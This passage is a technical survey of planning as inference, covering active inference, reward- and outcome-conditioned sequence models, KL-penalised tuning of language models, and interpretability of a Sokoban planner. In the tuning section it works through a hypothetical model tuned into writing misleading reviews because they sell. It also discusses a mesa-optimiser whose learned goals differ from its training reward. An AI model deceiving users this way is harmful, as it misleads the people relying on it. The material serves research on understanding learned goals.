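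Without its novelty terms but with its penalty for ambiguity, the full planner never succeeded. Every unexplored square looked maximally ambiguous and nothing rewarded exploring, so the agent spent every episode bumping into the wall next to the start. In a second maze, the direct route worked half the time, and a safe detour went through squares whose effects the agent had to learn. The full planner took the detour in all 300 episodes. The planner without epistemic corrections never tried the detour, and reached the goal 146 times by taking the direct route.

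These mazes suit a curious agent because exploring them is rarely fatal and there is little to learn, and the paper lists both as conditions for its results. The results do show that seeking novelty and avoiding ambiguity are separate drives, and that an agent driven only to avoid ambiguity may do nothing useful.

### Belief or desire

The maze agent's goal prior says that it will find the reward with probability 0.78. Is that a belief or a desire?

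Friston and colleagues call preferred outcomes prior beliefs. If we take this literally, desires are not a separate kind of mental state in active inference. Being thirsty would mean expecting to drink, and drinking would make the expectation come true. Millidge and colleagues describe the agent's model as biased because it predicts that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled, and connect this with theories of the mind that reject a sharp boundary between perception and action.

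One advantage of this view is that goals and information are in the same units, so the agent can compare them without a separate rule for trading one off against the other. The maze agent gives up one bit of information when that improves its expected log preference by more than one bit. Still, somebody had to choose the 2 in $e^2$. Doubling it would double the weight of the reward relative to information, as one would expect from making a desire stronger.

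The other view is that beliefs and desires still differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe's example was a shopper with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything the shopper buys. The two lists might be identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

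By this standard the goal prior is a desire. After each move, van de Laar and colleagues' agent uses what it has seen to update its beliefs about the state, but it does not change the goal prior. Suppose the agent also had an ordinary belief that rewards occur 78% of the time, based on the equivalent of ten observations. Twenty observations in a row without a reward would reduce that figure to 26%. The goal prior would stay at 78%, and the agent would go on choosing moves that bring its observations closer to that rate.

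The goal prior counts as a desire because the agent compares its predictions with it and picks the action that makes the difference smaller. The agent doesn't act to make the arms as reliable as its table lists them, so that table is a belief, even though the agent never revises it. Desires can also change, as people's tastes do with experience, so whether something is fixed doesn't settle whether it is a desire.

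How researchers specify these agents also favours the second view. Van de Laar and colleagues put a tilde over the goal prior so that readers don't confuse it with the agent's prediction of the same observation. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* defines an agent by a prediction model and a preference model. If both models were beliefs in the ordinary sense, the agent would contradict itself, because it would believe that it has no chance of finding a reward at the cue and also that it has a 78% chance wherever it is. The two are consistent if they are different attitudes. So active inference shows that a desire can be written as a probability distribution, but it doesn't show that there are no desires.

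### Looking for the goal in a network

Someone reverse-engineering an active inference agent's network may not find its preferences represented separately from its predictions. The two have the same form in active inference, and training could merge them, whereas in control as inference the goals at least start out as a separate table.

After the cue points to the right arm, the agent's prediction gives odds of 9 to 1 for finding the reward there, and its goal prior favours finding it over missing it by about 55 to 1. If a network stored only the product, about 491 to 1, researchers could read it as the forecast of a system that gives the arm a 99.8% chance of holding the reward. They would find no separate goal component to show that this reading was wrong.

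Changing the evidence would help distinguish the merged table from an ordinary forecaster. If the arm started paying out only half the time, an ordinary forecaster would eventually come down to even odds. The merged table would settle at 55 to 1, because the preference would still multiply the odds the agent had learned. But the excess could be a correction for the training data instead of a preference, as with the double-weighted classifier.

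Curiosity is harder to find, because no table stores it. Van de Laar and colleagues also ran their maze with the preference for the reward set to zero, which made the goal prior flat. The agent still chose to go to the cue. The formula for scoring plans made it seek information, and a researcher who examined every probability in its model would find nothing that favoured one outcome over another.

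## Sequence models conditioned on outcomes or tuned on reward

In most of the planners described so far, researchers supplied the model of the world, but a neural network can also learn one from recordings of behaviour. Researchers hide parts of recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, and train the network to predict what is missing. The trained network can then forecast by predicting future states, or plan by predicting the actions that go with a good result the researchers have filled in.

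### Hiding parts of a recording

*Uni[MASK]* (Carroll, Paradise and colleagues, 2022) did this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The recordings came from a simulated agent that usually made the best move. They contained the state, action and return-to-go at each step. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end.

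Carroll and colleagues hid a different random selection of entries each time. A ten-step recording has about two million possible selections, so the network was rarely trained on any particular task. It could still do all of the following with a single set of weights.

| Given | Hidden | Task |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions so far | Everything later | Forecasting |
| States and actions so far | Next action | Imitating the recorded agent |
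| Final state | Everything earlier | Reconstructing the past |
| States and actions so far, and a chosen final state | Next action | Reaching a goal |
| States and actions so far, and a chosen return | Next action | Earning a reward |

As with the alarm and the lever machine, the same query can serve two purposes. Given the agent's first and last states, the network outputs the same first move whether someone is reconstructing a journey or planning one.

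This generality lowers performance on harder tasks. In a maze with continuous movement, the general network earned an average reward of 2.20 when asked for a high return, compared with 2.64 for a network trained only for that purpose. Further training on that one task raised the general network's reward to 2.73. The general training had therefore taught it something useful for planning, even though most of that training was unrelated to earning rewards.

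### Asking for a return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier model of this kind that predicts only actions. The model is a transformer trained to predict each action from the preceding returns-to-go, states and actions. To use it, an operator enters the return they want. The surrounding program carries out the predicted action, lowers the target return by the reward received, and runs the model again to predict the next action.

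In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. It received a reward for reaching the door only if it had picked up the key. It learned from 10,000 episodes of random moves.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.1% |
| Copying all the recordings | 1.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning, a standard method that learns values | 13.3% |
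| Decision Transformer, asked for success | 94.6% |
| Copying only the successful recordings | 95.1% |

The agents in the recordings moved at random, and the successful episodes were the ones in which they happened to pick up the key. A network that predicts what successful agents did will therefore pick up the key, even though no recorded agent was heading for the door. The last two rows are almost equal because conditioning on success has much the same effect as discarding the failed episodes.

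Chen and colleagues also trained a version to predict the return instead of receiving it. It predicted whether each episode would succeed and updated that prediction as the episode went on. It attended mainly to the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

Later work produced a family of these models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls trajectory stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer and describes variants designed to address it. Stitching means joining parts of different recordings. If some recordings go from a village to a mountain pass and others go from the pass to the summit, a planner that learns values can find a route from the village to the summit. A model that predicts what successful travellers from the village did has no examples to draw on.

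### Generating a whole plan at once

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates all the states and actions of a plan together. Like many image generators, it starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. Diffuser can stitch paths together. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two of them.

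Diffuser samples histories from the distribution

$$\tilde p(\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ comes from the recordings and $h(\tau)$ is an extra factor. Janner and colleagues explain that $h$ can hold past evidence, a goal to reach, or a reward. For a goal, the program fixes the first and last states and Diffuser fills in the middle, much as an image generator can fill in a missing part of a photograph.

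On a set of mazes, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, compared with 47.0 for the best alternative. The training recordings showed movement between random locations, and the researchers could change the goal without retraining. When they moved the goal at the start of every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 and the best alternative scored 21.5, even though it had access to the true dynamics of the maze.

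Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser only to predict the effects of actions, with a conventional algorithm doing the planning. That combination did no better than random. So we can't always divide a system like this into a harmless world model and a separate planner. Diffuser plans with the same sampling process it uses to predict, but with different entries fixed.

### Credit for luck and for hidden knowledge

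Like the lever machine, these models are too optimistic about luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that are equally common in the recordings. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. Among the recordings with a return of 1, two thirds used the first action and one third used the second. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

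Paster and colleagues proved exactly when conditioning on an outcome can reliably bring it about, assuming unlimited data. Learning that the outcome happened must not change the probability of any next state, given the moves so far. A return of 1 fails this test because it is evidence that the gamble succeeded.

Their remedy groups recordings so that which group a recording falls in does not depend on luck, then labels each recording with its group's average return. Asking for a return of 1 then means asking for behaviour that earns 1 on average. The best possible expected score in each of their tests is 1.

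| Task | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | Conditioning on average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

A model can also fail when the recorded agents knew something that the recordings leave out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise. In the recordings, every purchase and every sale is followed by a profit, so a model trained on them will buy or sell at random and predict a profit either way. Following earlier work, the paper calls this an auto-suggestive delusion.

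This repeats the barometer mistake of treating an intervention as evidence. The expert's decision to buy was evidence that the stock would rise, but the model's own decision is an intervention and gives no evidence about the stock. A transformer that treats both decisions as ordinary entries in a sequence cannot distinguish them.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that had fifteen switches. The experts in the recordings knew the whole code, in which ten digits were always the same and five changed. The trained model flipped some of the last five switches and wrongly predicted that the lock would open. Further training on its own attempts, labelled with their real results, reduced the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. This training only taught the model how little its own moves revealed about the code. It still didn't know the code, so its rate of opening the lock barely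 changed, from 16% to 17%.

### Planning for someone else's later choices

As in the mountain race, a conditioned model assumes that its own later choices will be like the ones in its data. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

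Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, so a third of their wins start with one. A model conditioned on winning also starts with a diamond a third of the time, but it then always plays two more diamonds, because no other continuation wins.

More data from random players would not help, because one third correctly describes what the winners among them did. Data from the model's own games would help, and the table shows the result of recording those games, training on them and conditioning on a win again.

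| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Douglas and colleagues found the same improvement in tic-tac-toe. They trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and played it against random opponents. When it moved first, it scored 0.71 on average, with a draw counted as half a win. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83.

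They suggest that developers might sometimes leave these faults in place as a safeguard, since a model that mispredicts its own later actions is a less capable agent. The safeguard would be fragile, because the usual methods for turning a language model into an assistant train it on its own outputs, which removes the faults.

### Incoherence, and why retraining reduces it

Karwowski and Douglas turned this into a general theory. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the log of the probability of success if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its own policy $\pi$ from then on. A policy is coherent if its action probabilities match these values:

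$$\pi^\delta(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(Q^\pi(s,a)/\delta\big)$$

The number $\delta$ sets how strongly the policy should favour better actions. Incoherence is the divergence between the actual policy and this one, averaged over the states that the agent visits and added up over time:

$$\kappa_\delta(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\,D\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^\delta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]$$

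After one round of conditioning in the card game, the model always wins if it starts with a diamond and wins half the time if it starts with a heart. With $\delta=1$, a coherent policy would start with a diamond two-thirds of the time. The model does so one-third of the time, which gives an incoherence of 1/3 bit. A second round of conditioning reduces this to 0.08 bits, and a third round reduces it to zero.

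Coherence is distinct from playing well. After three rounds of retraining, the model is perfectly coherent for $\delta=1$ but still loses one game in six. A fourth round improves its play but makes it slightly incoherent by this measure, because it now favours the diamond more than a model coherent for $\delta=1$ would. The result that incoherence disappears therefore requires $\delta$ to shrink as retraining continues. In tic-tac-toe, a related measure from the earlier paper fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63, while the model's play kept improving.

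Retraining works because each round multiplies the probability of every action by its chance of success under the current policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)$$

If $p$ is the chance of success after each action, the average chance of success changes from $\mathbb{E}[p]$ to $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$, which is never smaller. The same argument applies at later steps, and better choices there change the values of earlier actions, as when the value of starting with a diamond rose from a quarter to one.

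Karwowski and Douglas state this result for expected total reward, but they prove it for the probability of success. These are equivalent when the only reward is for winning, but on the lever machine, conditioning raised the chance of success and lowered the expected reward. Retraining corrects a model's underestimate of how good its later choices will be, but the model may still overestimate how likely chance events are to turn out well.

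The theory may also help explain when reinforcement learning works in practice. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the action that looks best if later actions are random is in fact the best. In such environments, a model's mistaken assumption about its later choices does no harm.

### Lower temperatures and folded rewards

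Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining has the same effect as two other procedures. One is to lower the temperature, a number that divides every reward before the exponential. The other is to add the log of each action's current posterior probability to its reward, then condition again from the original prior.

In the card game, a game that starts with a heart has a success probability of 1/2, so its reward is $\ln(1/2)$. Dividing this reward by a temperature of one third triples it, which changes the probability to 1/8. Conditioning random play on success once then gives the diamond a probability of 0.67, the same as after three rounds of retraining.

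| Procedure | What changes | Matches retraining when results are random? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the latest log probabilities to the original reward | Reward, by one round each time | Yes |
| Adding them to the already modified reward | Reward, doubling the rounds each time | No |
| Lowering the temperature | Scale of the reward | No |

Karwowski and Douglas give an example with two states, where success has probability 1/3 in one and 2/3 in the other. Action A reaches the better state a quarter of the time and action B half the time. After two rounds of retraining, the policy chooses A with probability 0.410, while halving the temperature gives 0.412.

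The gap starts small but grows. After ten rounds of retraining, the probability of A is 0.14, and it continues towards zero. Dividing the temperature by ten instead gives 0.33, and no lower temperature brings the probability below one third. At very low temperatures, the chance of success is negligible except from the better state, so conditioning compares only the chances of reaching that state, which are 1/4 and 1/2.

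Folding makes it harder to read a system's goals from its rewards. The original reward might apply only to the final result, but the folded version is a table with an entry for every action along the way. A researcher who found this table could mistake one goal for many small ones.

### Tuning a language model on reward

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then tune it on reward. The reward often comes from a second network, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. If tuning maximised this reward alone, the ideal result would be a model that always produced its single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the base model. With $p(x)$ for the base model's probability of a text $x$, the objective is

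$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D[\pi\,\|\,p]$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the penalty and not a backward message. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best model for this objective is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reason is that one can rewrite the objective as $\beta\ln Z-\beta D[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first part doesn't depend on the tuned model, so the best that tuning can do is bring the divergence from $\pi^*$ down to zero. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood.

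Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Factor for the second answer | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 1 |

A language model has to sample from this posterior one word at a time. The ideal tuned model weights each possible next word by its base probability times the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's possible continuations after that word. That average is a backward message. To choose the next word correctly, the network therefore has to account for how the finished text is likely to score, whether it computes this as it writes or learned it during tuning.

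Optimism about luck isn't a problem when the model only writes an answer, because adding a word to a text has one possible result. It can be a problem for an agent that uses websites or talks to people, because the same action can get different replies. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same posterior formula for whole histories instead of single answers. If those histories include outside replies, the exact posterior also makes favourable replies more likely, which tuning the model cannot do.

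In practice, tuning only approximates the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the tuning early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in tuning experiments, such as the nearly linear relation between reward and the square root of the divergence from the base model.

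Developers can also sample from the posterior without changing the network. In the two-answer example with $\beta=0.25$, a scaffold could ask the base model for answers and keep every copy of the second answer but only 1.8% of the copies of the first. The second answer would then make up 86% of the answers kept. Someone who reverse-engineered the network would find an unchanged text predictor.

### What "it only computes a posterior" is worth

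Korbak and colleagues use this result to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model's output, and some methods that bring a model close to a target distribution work well but are not reinforcement learning. They conclude that the target distribution explains the success of tuning better than reward maximisation does.

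That is a reasonable view of why tuned models stay fluent and varied, but it doesn't imply that they have no goals. The formula holds for any reward, so it describes models tuned to give accurate answers, to flatter users or to sell insurance.

As with the alarm, the same numbers could come from a real observation. If a patient has a rare disease with probability 0.1, and a test result is 2.7 times as likely with the disease as without it, the posterior probability of the disease is also 0.23. In reward tuning, the factor of 2.7 instead reflects how highly a person or a network scores an answer.

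The penalty indicates how much the reward has changed the model, but not the purpose of the change. In the two-answer example, the tuned model is 0.11 bits from the base model at $\beta=1$ and 2.3 bits away at $\beta=0.25$, out of a possible 3.3. Tuning for accuracy can change a model a lot, and even a small change towards a harmful answer may matter.

Suppose the first answer is an honest product review, the second is a misleading one, and the reward is 1 for a sale, which only the misleading review produces. A model tuned with $\beta=0.25$ then writes the misleading review 86% of the time. Its output distribution is exactly the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe, and tuning has made the misleading review common because it sells the product.

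## Trained networks whose algorithm has been identified

A trained network's update rule is the formula that turns its internal values at one step into its values at the next. The purpose of the computation is a separate question, which depends on what the values represent, where the output goes and which outcomes the process favours. Researchers who have examined the internals of trained networks have found very different amounts of evidence about the update rule and about the purpose. The most complete case so far is a network that plays a puzzle game.

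### A puzzle player with no built-in model

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a network that plays Sokoban well. Its training is model-free, meaning that it isn't given a model of what its moves do. It has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network solves more levels when it gets extra computing time before its first move, as a planner would, but learned rules of thumb could perhaps produce the same effect.

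In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They counted the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the 32 numbers a layer holds for one square. One set predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network itself had computed most of the answer.

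The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn over the whole board. Bush and colleagues saw several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles a standard method called bidirectional search. In some levels the decoded plan first followed an obvious route, then changed to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

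They then edited the plans in 400 levels built to have a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. Each edit marked the short route as "never" and pointed the first square of the long route along that route. An edit succeeded only if the player then solved the level using the long route.

| Layer edited | Player's path | Same, random edit | Box's path | Same, random edit |
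|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied widely, but the gap is large in most columns. The edit supplied only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. Reaching the same end by a different route is better evidence of a goal than the decoded arrows, because a network that only predicted a player's moves could contain the same arrows.

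### Channels that hold paths

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the algorithm itself in a network of the same design. The network had trained for two billion steps, with a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

The paths can be read without probes because 59 of the network's 96 channels hold them directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

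Wiping the 59 path channels' memory between steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The paths grow through kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start a path beside them. Plan extension kernels then push a high value one square further along the channel's direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so paths tend to turn only when necessary.

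Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels carry these back along the path until the dead-end route fades and another can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive, the neighbouring part of the path remained in 85% of cases in the long-range channels and 49% in the short-range ones. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the direction channels suppress one another and the strongest remains active.

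The network then converts the finished path into a move. The path channels for boxes feed those for the player, which feed channels that select the next action, and these feed the network's output. Editing the action-selecting channels made the player take a chosen alternative move 99.7% of the time, and editing the path channels for boxes and the player did so 88.1% of the time.

This account is detailed but incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason. They found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

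### Plans that fade with distance

The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. On a 40 by 40 board, its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares and failed to join up. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the paths by 1.2, and the network could then solve the level. On a family of zigzag levels, the same change raised the largest size it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

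A simplified calculation shows why a small change can have a large effect. If a path kept 85% of its strength at each square, it would have 14% left after 12 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, so the path would no longer fade. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 119%, and the path would grow eightfold over the same distance. The real network isn't linear, but on the 40 by 40 board a factor of 1.4 did cause the plan to get stuck in a loop and values elsewhere to change chaotically.

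This repair is good evidence that the researchers had found the right update rule, because they used the rule to explain a failure and then to fix it. It is weaker evidence about what the paths are for, because a network that only forecast another player's routes could have the same weakness and be fixed the same way.

### What the player prefers

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested which routes the network chooses. They used a level with two routes from a box to its target, 13 and 7 squares long, and wrote both into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although the extra six pushes would reduce its reward by at least 0.6. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short route.

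In ordinary play, the network usually takes short routes because they join up sooner. Its training reward penalised length directly, but the path values don't record length.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, with a learned value function that differs slightly from its training reward. There is strong evidence for an internal search that ends with boxes on targets, but the evidence for a separate value function is weaker because the same numbers represent the route and determine which route is chosen. The long-route result could occur simply because the search selects whichever route connects first or most strongly. Under either explanation, inferring the network's preferences directly from its training reward would give the wrong answer in this case.

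### Predictors that track hidden states

Researchers have also examined the internals of networks trained only to predict tokens, usually ones generated by a hidden Markov model. The best predictor keeps a belief state, which is the posterior distribution over the Markov model's hidden state, and updates it after each token.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such data and used linear regression to look for the belief state in their activations. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered this fractal from the network's 64 activation values per token. As a control, the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, and the regression then failed.

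A second process tested whether the network stored only its next-token prediction. This process produces two random bits, then a third determined by whether the first two differ. The second bit is random regardless of the first, but a good predictor must remember the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$).

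Shai and colleagues found the posterior in the network but not the rule that produces it. They made no interventions, and they say they did not test whether the network has a circuit for Bayesian updating.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved to ordinary language models and added interventions. They gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which are unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the represented belief with another over the last ten tokens, the model's prediction shifted to match the new belief, often about as accurately as the unedited model predicted from the real sequence. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect.

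These edits show that the models use something in that part of their activations to predict. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the edits may have worked only by changing the models' representation of those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects predictions of later tokens.

Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for similar structures and found support from both prediction and intervention for one group of features.

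The update rule is also less certain than the decoded posteriors suggest. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 language models with standard algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single class of algorithm matched the language models throughout. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process and examined its weights. The network gathered the most recent tokens and applied an almost optimal linear formula to the last eight, instead of carrying a belief forward from step to step.

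A few recent tokens often determine most of the posterior, so a probe might find a good approximation of it even in a network that never updates a posterior. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter test for claims about a transformer's internal states. The claimed states must reproduce transitions in held-out data, and interventions on them must have the predicted effects.

A predictor can represent the beliefs of agents without being an agent itself. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer only to predict what came next in the interaction between two agents, both simple automata that respond to each other's outputs. Probes recovered a separate belief state for each automaton with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing one of these beliefs moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the correct answer for the new belief, although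 this did not work for every pair of automata they tried.

### The same posterior after training on reward

Networks trained to predict can have belief states, but agents need them too, as the robot in fog does, so finding one in a network is not by itself evidence against goals. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) studied networks trained by reward to estimate the value of actions, and measured how much information their internal states shared with the Bayesian posterior.

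Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens to a network's posterior when training changes from prediction to choosing actions for reward. They trained small networks to predict a process whose hidden state had two parts, then trained them to choose tokens as actions, with a reward that depended on only one part. They asked whether the networks still represented the other part and, separately, whether the networks' decisions still responded to it.

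In the transformers, every ordinary training method left the information relevant to predicting the next token at least 90% as decodable as before, but the effect of that information on decisions varied much more. Training on a demonstrator's answers left the information 98% as decodable but cut its effect on decisions to 15% of the original level. Training on reward, with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, earned the same reward and left the effect unchanged.

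A network can retain a posterior that its decisions no longer depend on. A network trained on reward can also keep the posterior it learned as a predictor and use it to choose actions. We can't tell from decoding the posterior which of these has happened, or whether the network only predicts.

### A description that fits every set of weights

Coppola's theorem about sigmoid transformers identifies an update rule without examining any particular network. In his construction, each token position is a variable, the attention weights say which variables are neighbours, and the feed-forward weights supply the factors. If a position receives beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ from two neighbours, its new belief is

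$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(m)$ is the log of the odds $m/(1-m)$, and $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, equal weights of 1 and $b=0$, the new belief is 0.73. Raising $w_0$ to 3 makes it 0.98. Both updates count as weighted belief propagation, on different graphs. The network might have a weight of 3 because the first neighbour is reliable, or because acting on its belief earned reward.

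Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because he builds the graph from the weights so that the two computations match. He responds to the objection that this makes the result trivial by pointing out that nobody designed transformers to do this, yet attention and the feed-forward layer correspond exactly to gathering messages and combining them. This is a real observation about the architecture, but it applies to every sigmoid transformer, regardless of training.

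Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain sigmoid transformer has goals. The network was certain to match the description whether or not it has goals, so by Bayes' rule, learning that it matches leaves the chance at 30%.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove a theorem that would mislead in the opposite direction. Any two sequences produced together, however they arose, could have come from two automata responding to each other. A town's daily temperature and rainfall can therefore be described exactly as a pair of interacting agents, but this doesn't show that the weather has goals.

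Descriptions like these are informative when they fit some cases better than others. For two automata that each have three memory states, where the second has three possible outputs, a predictor that treats them as one system may need 26 numbers to represent its beliefs, while tracking them separately takes 10. This saving depends on how the data arose, and Ehrlich and colleagues found that transformers exploit it. In Coppola's case, it would be informative to find that the variables in a particular network's graph correspond to identifiable things in the world.

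The theorem also depends on the sigmoid. Coppola trained a transformer with the ReLU, a standard alternative, to compute posteriors on small two-variable graphs. Its average error on new graphs was below 0.001, but he notes that its internal values may not be the ones belief propagation would compute.

### The evidence side by side

| Study | Evidence for the update rule | Evidence for what the computation does |
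|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Routes growing from both ends as the network runs | Edited plans changed the route, and the boxes still reached the targets |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Weights that extend, stop and prune paths | A traced chain from paths to moves, with edits along it |
| Shai and colleagues | Not tested | Known training on prediction |
| Balcells and colleagues | Not tested | Edited beliefs changed the next-token prediction |
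| Dai and colleagues, small transformer | Weights matching an eight-token formula | Known training on prediction |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Not tested | Edited beliefs changed the prediction |
| Coppola, theorem | An exact formula for every sigmoid layer | None |

A study can provide one kind of evidence without the other. Coppola gives an exact rule but no information about its use, while Balcells and colleagues show a use for the belief state without knowing how the model computes it.

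For the small predictors, much of the evidence about use comes from the researchers' own records, which show that they trained the networks only to predict. The type of output doesn't distinguish these networks from the ones that Li and colleagues trained to act, which also produce token probabilities. Someone without a network's training history would have to compare its outputs with the real frequencies and see how changing the reward or the data affects it.

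Interpreting the Sokoban network depended less on knowing its history, because Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the paths represented in the network led to its moves, and Bush and colleagues could observe the player finding another route to the targets.

### The Sokoban kernels on their own

Suppose a researcher had found only the local update rule in the Sokoban network, and didn't know what the channels stood for or where the output went. The kernels would show that values spread from square to square in four directions, and more easily in straight lines than around turns. They would also show that negative values travel back along a chain and that competing directions suppress one another. The researcher could reasonably conclude that the network searches for connected paths on a grid, and might notice that each square combines local summaries from its neighbours, much as in message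 passing.

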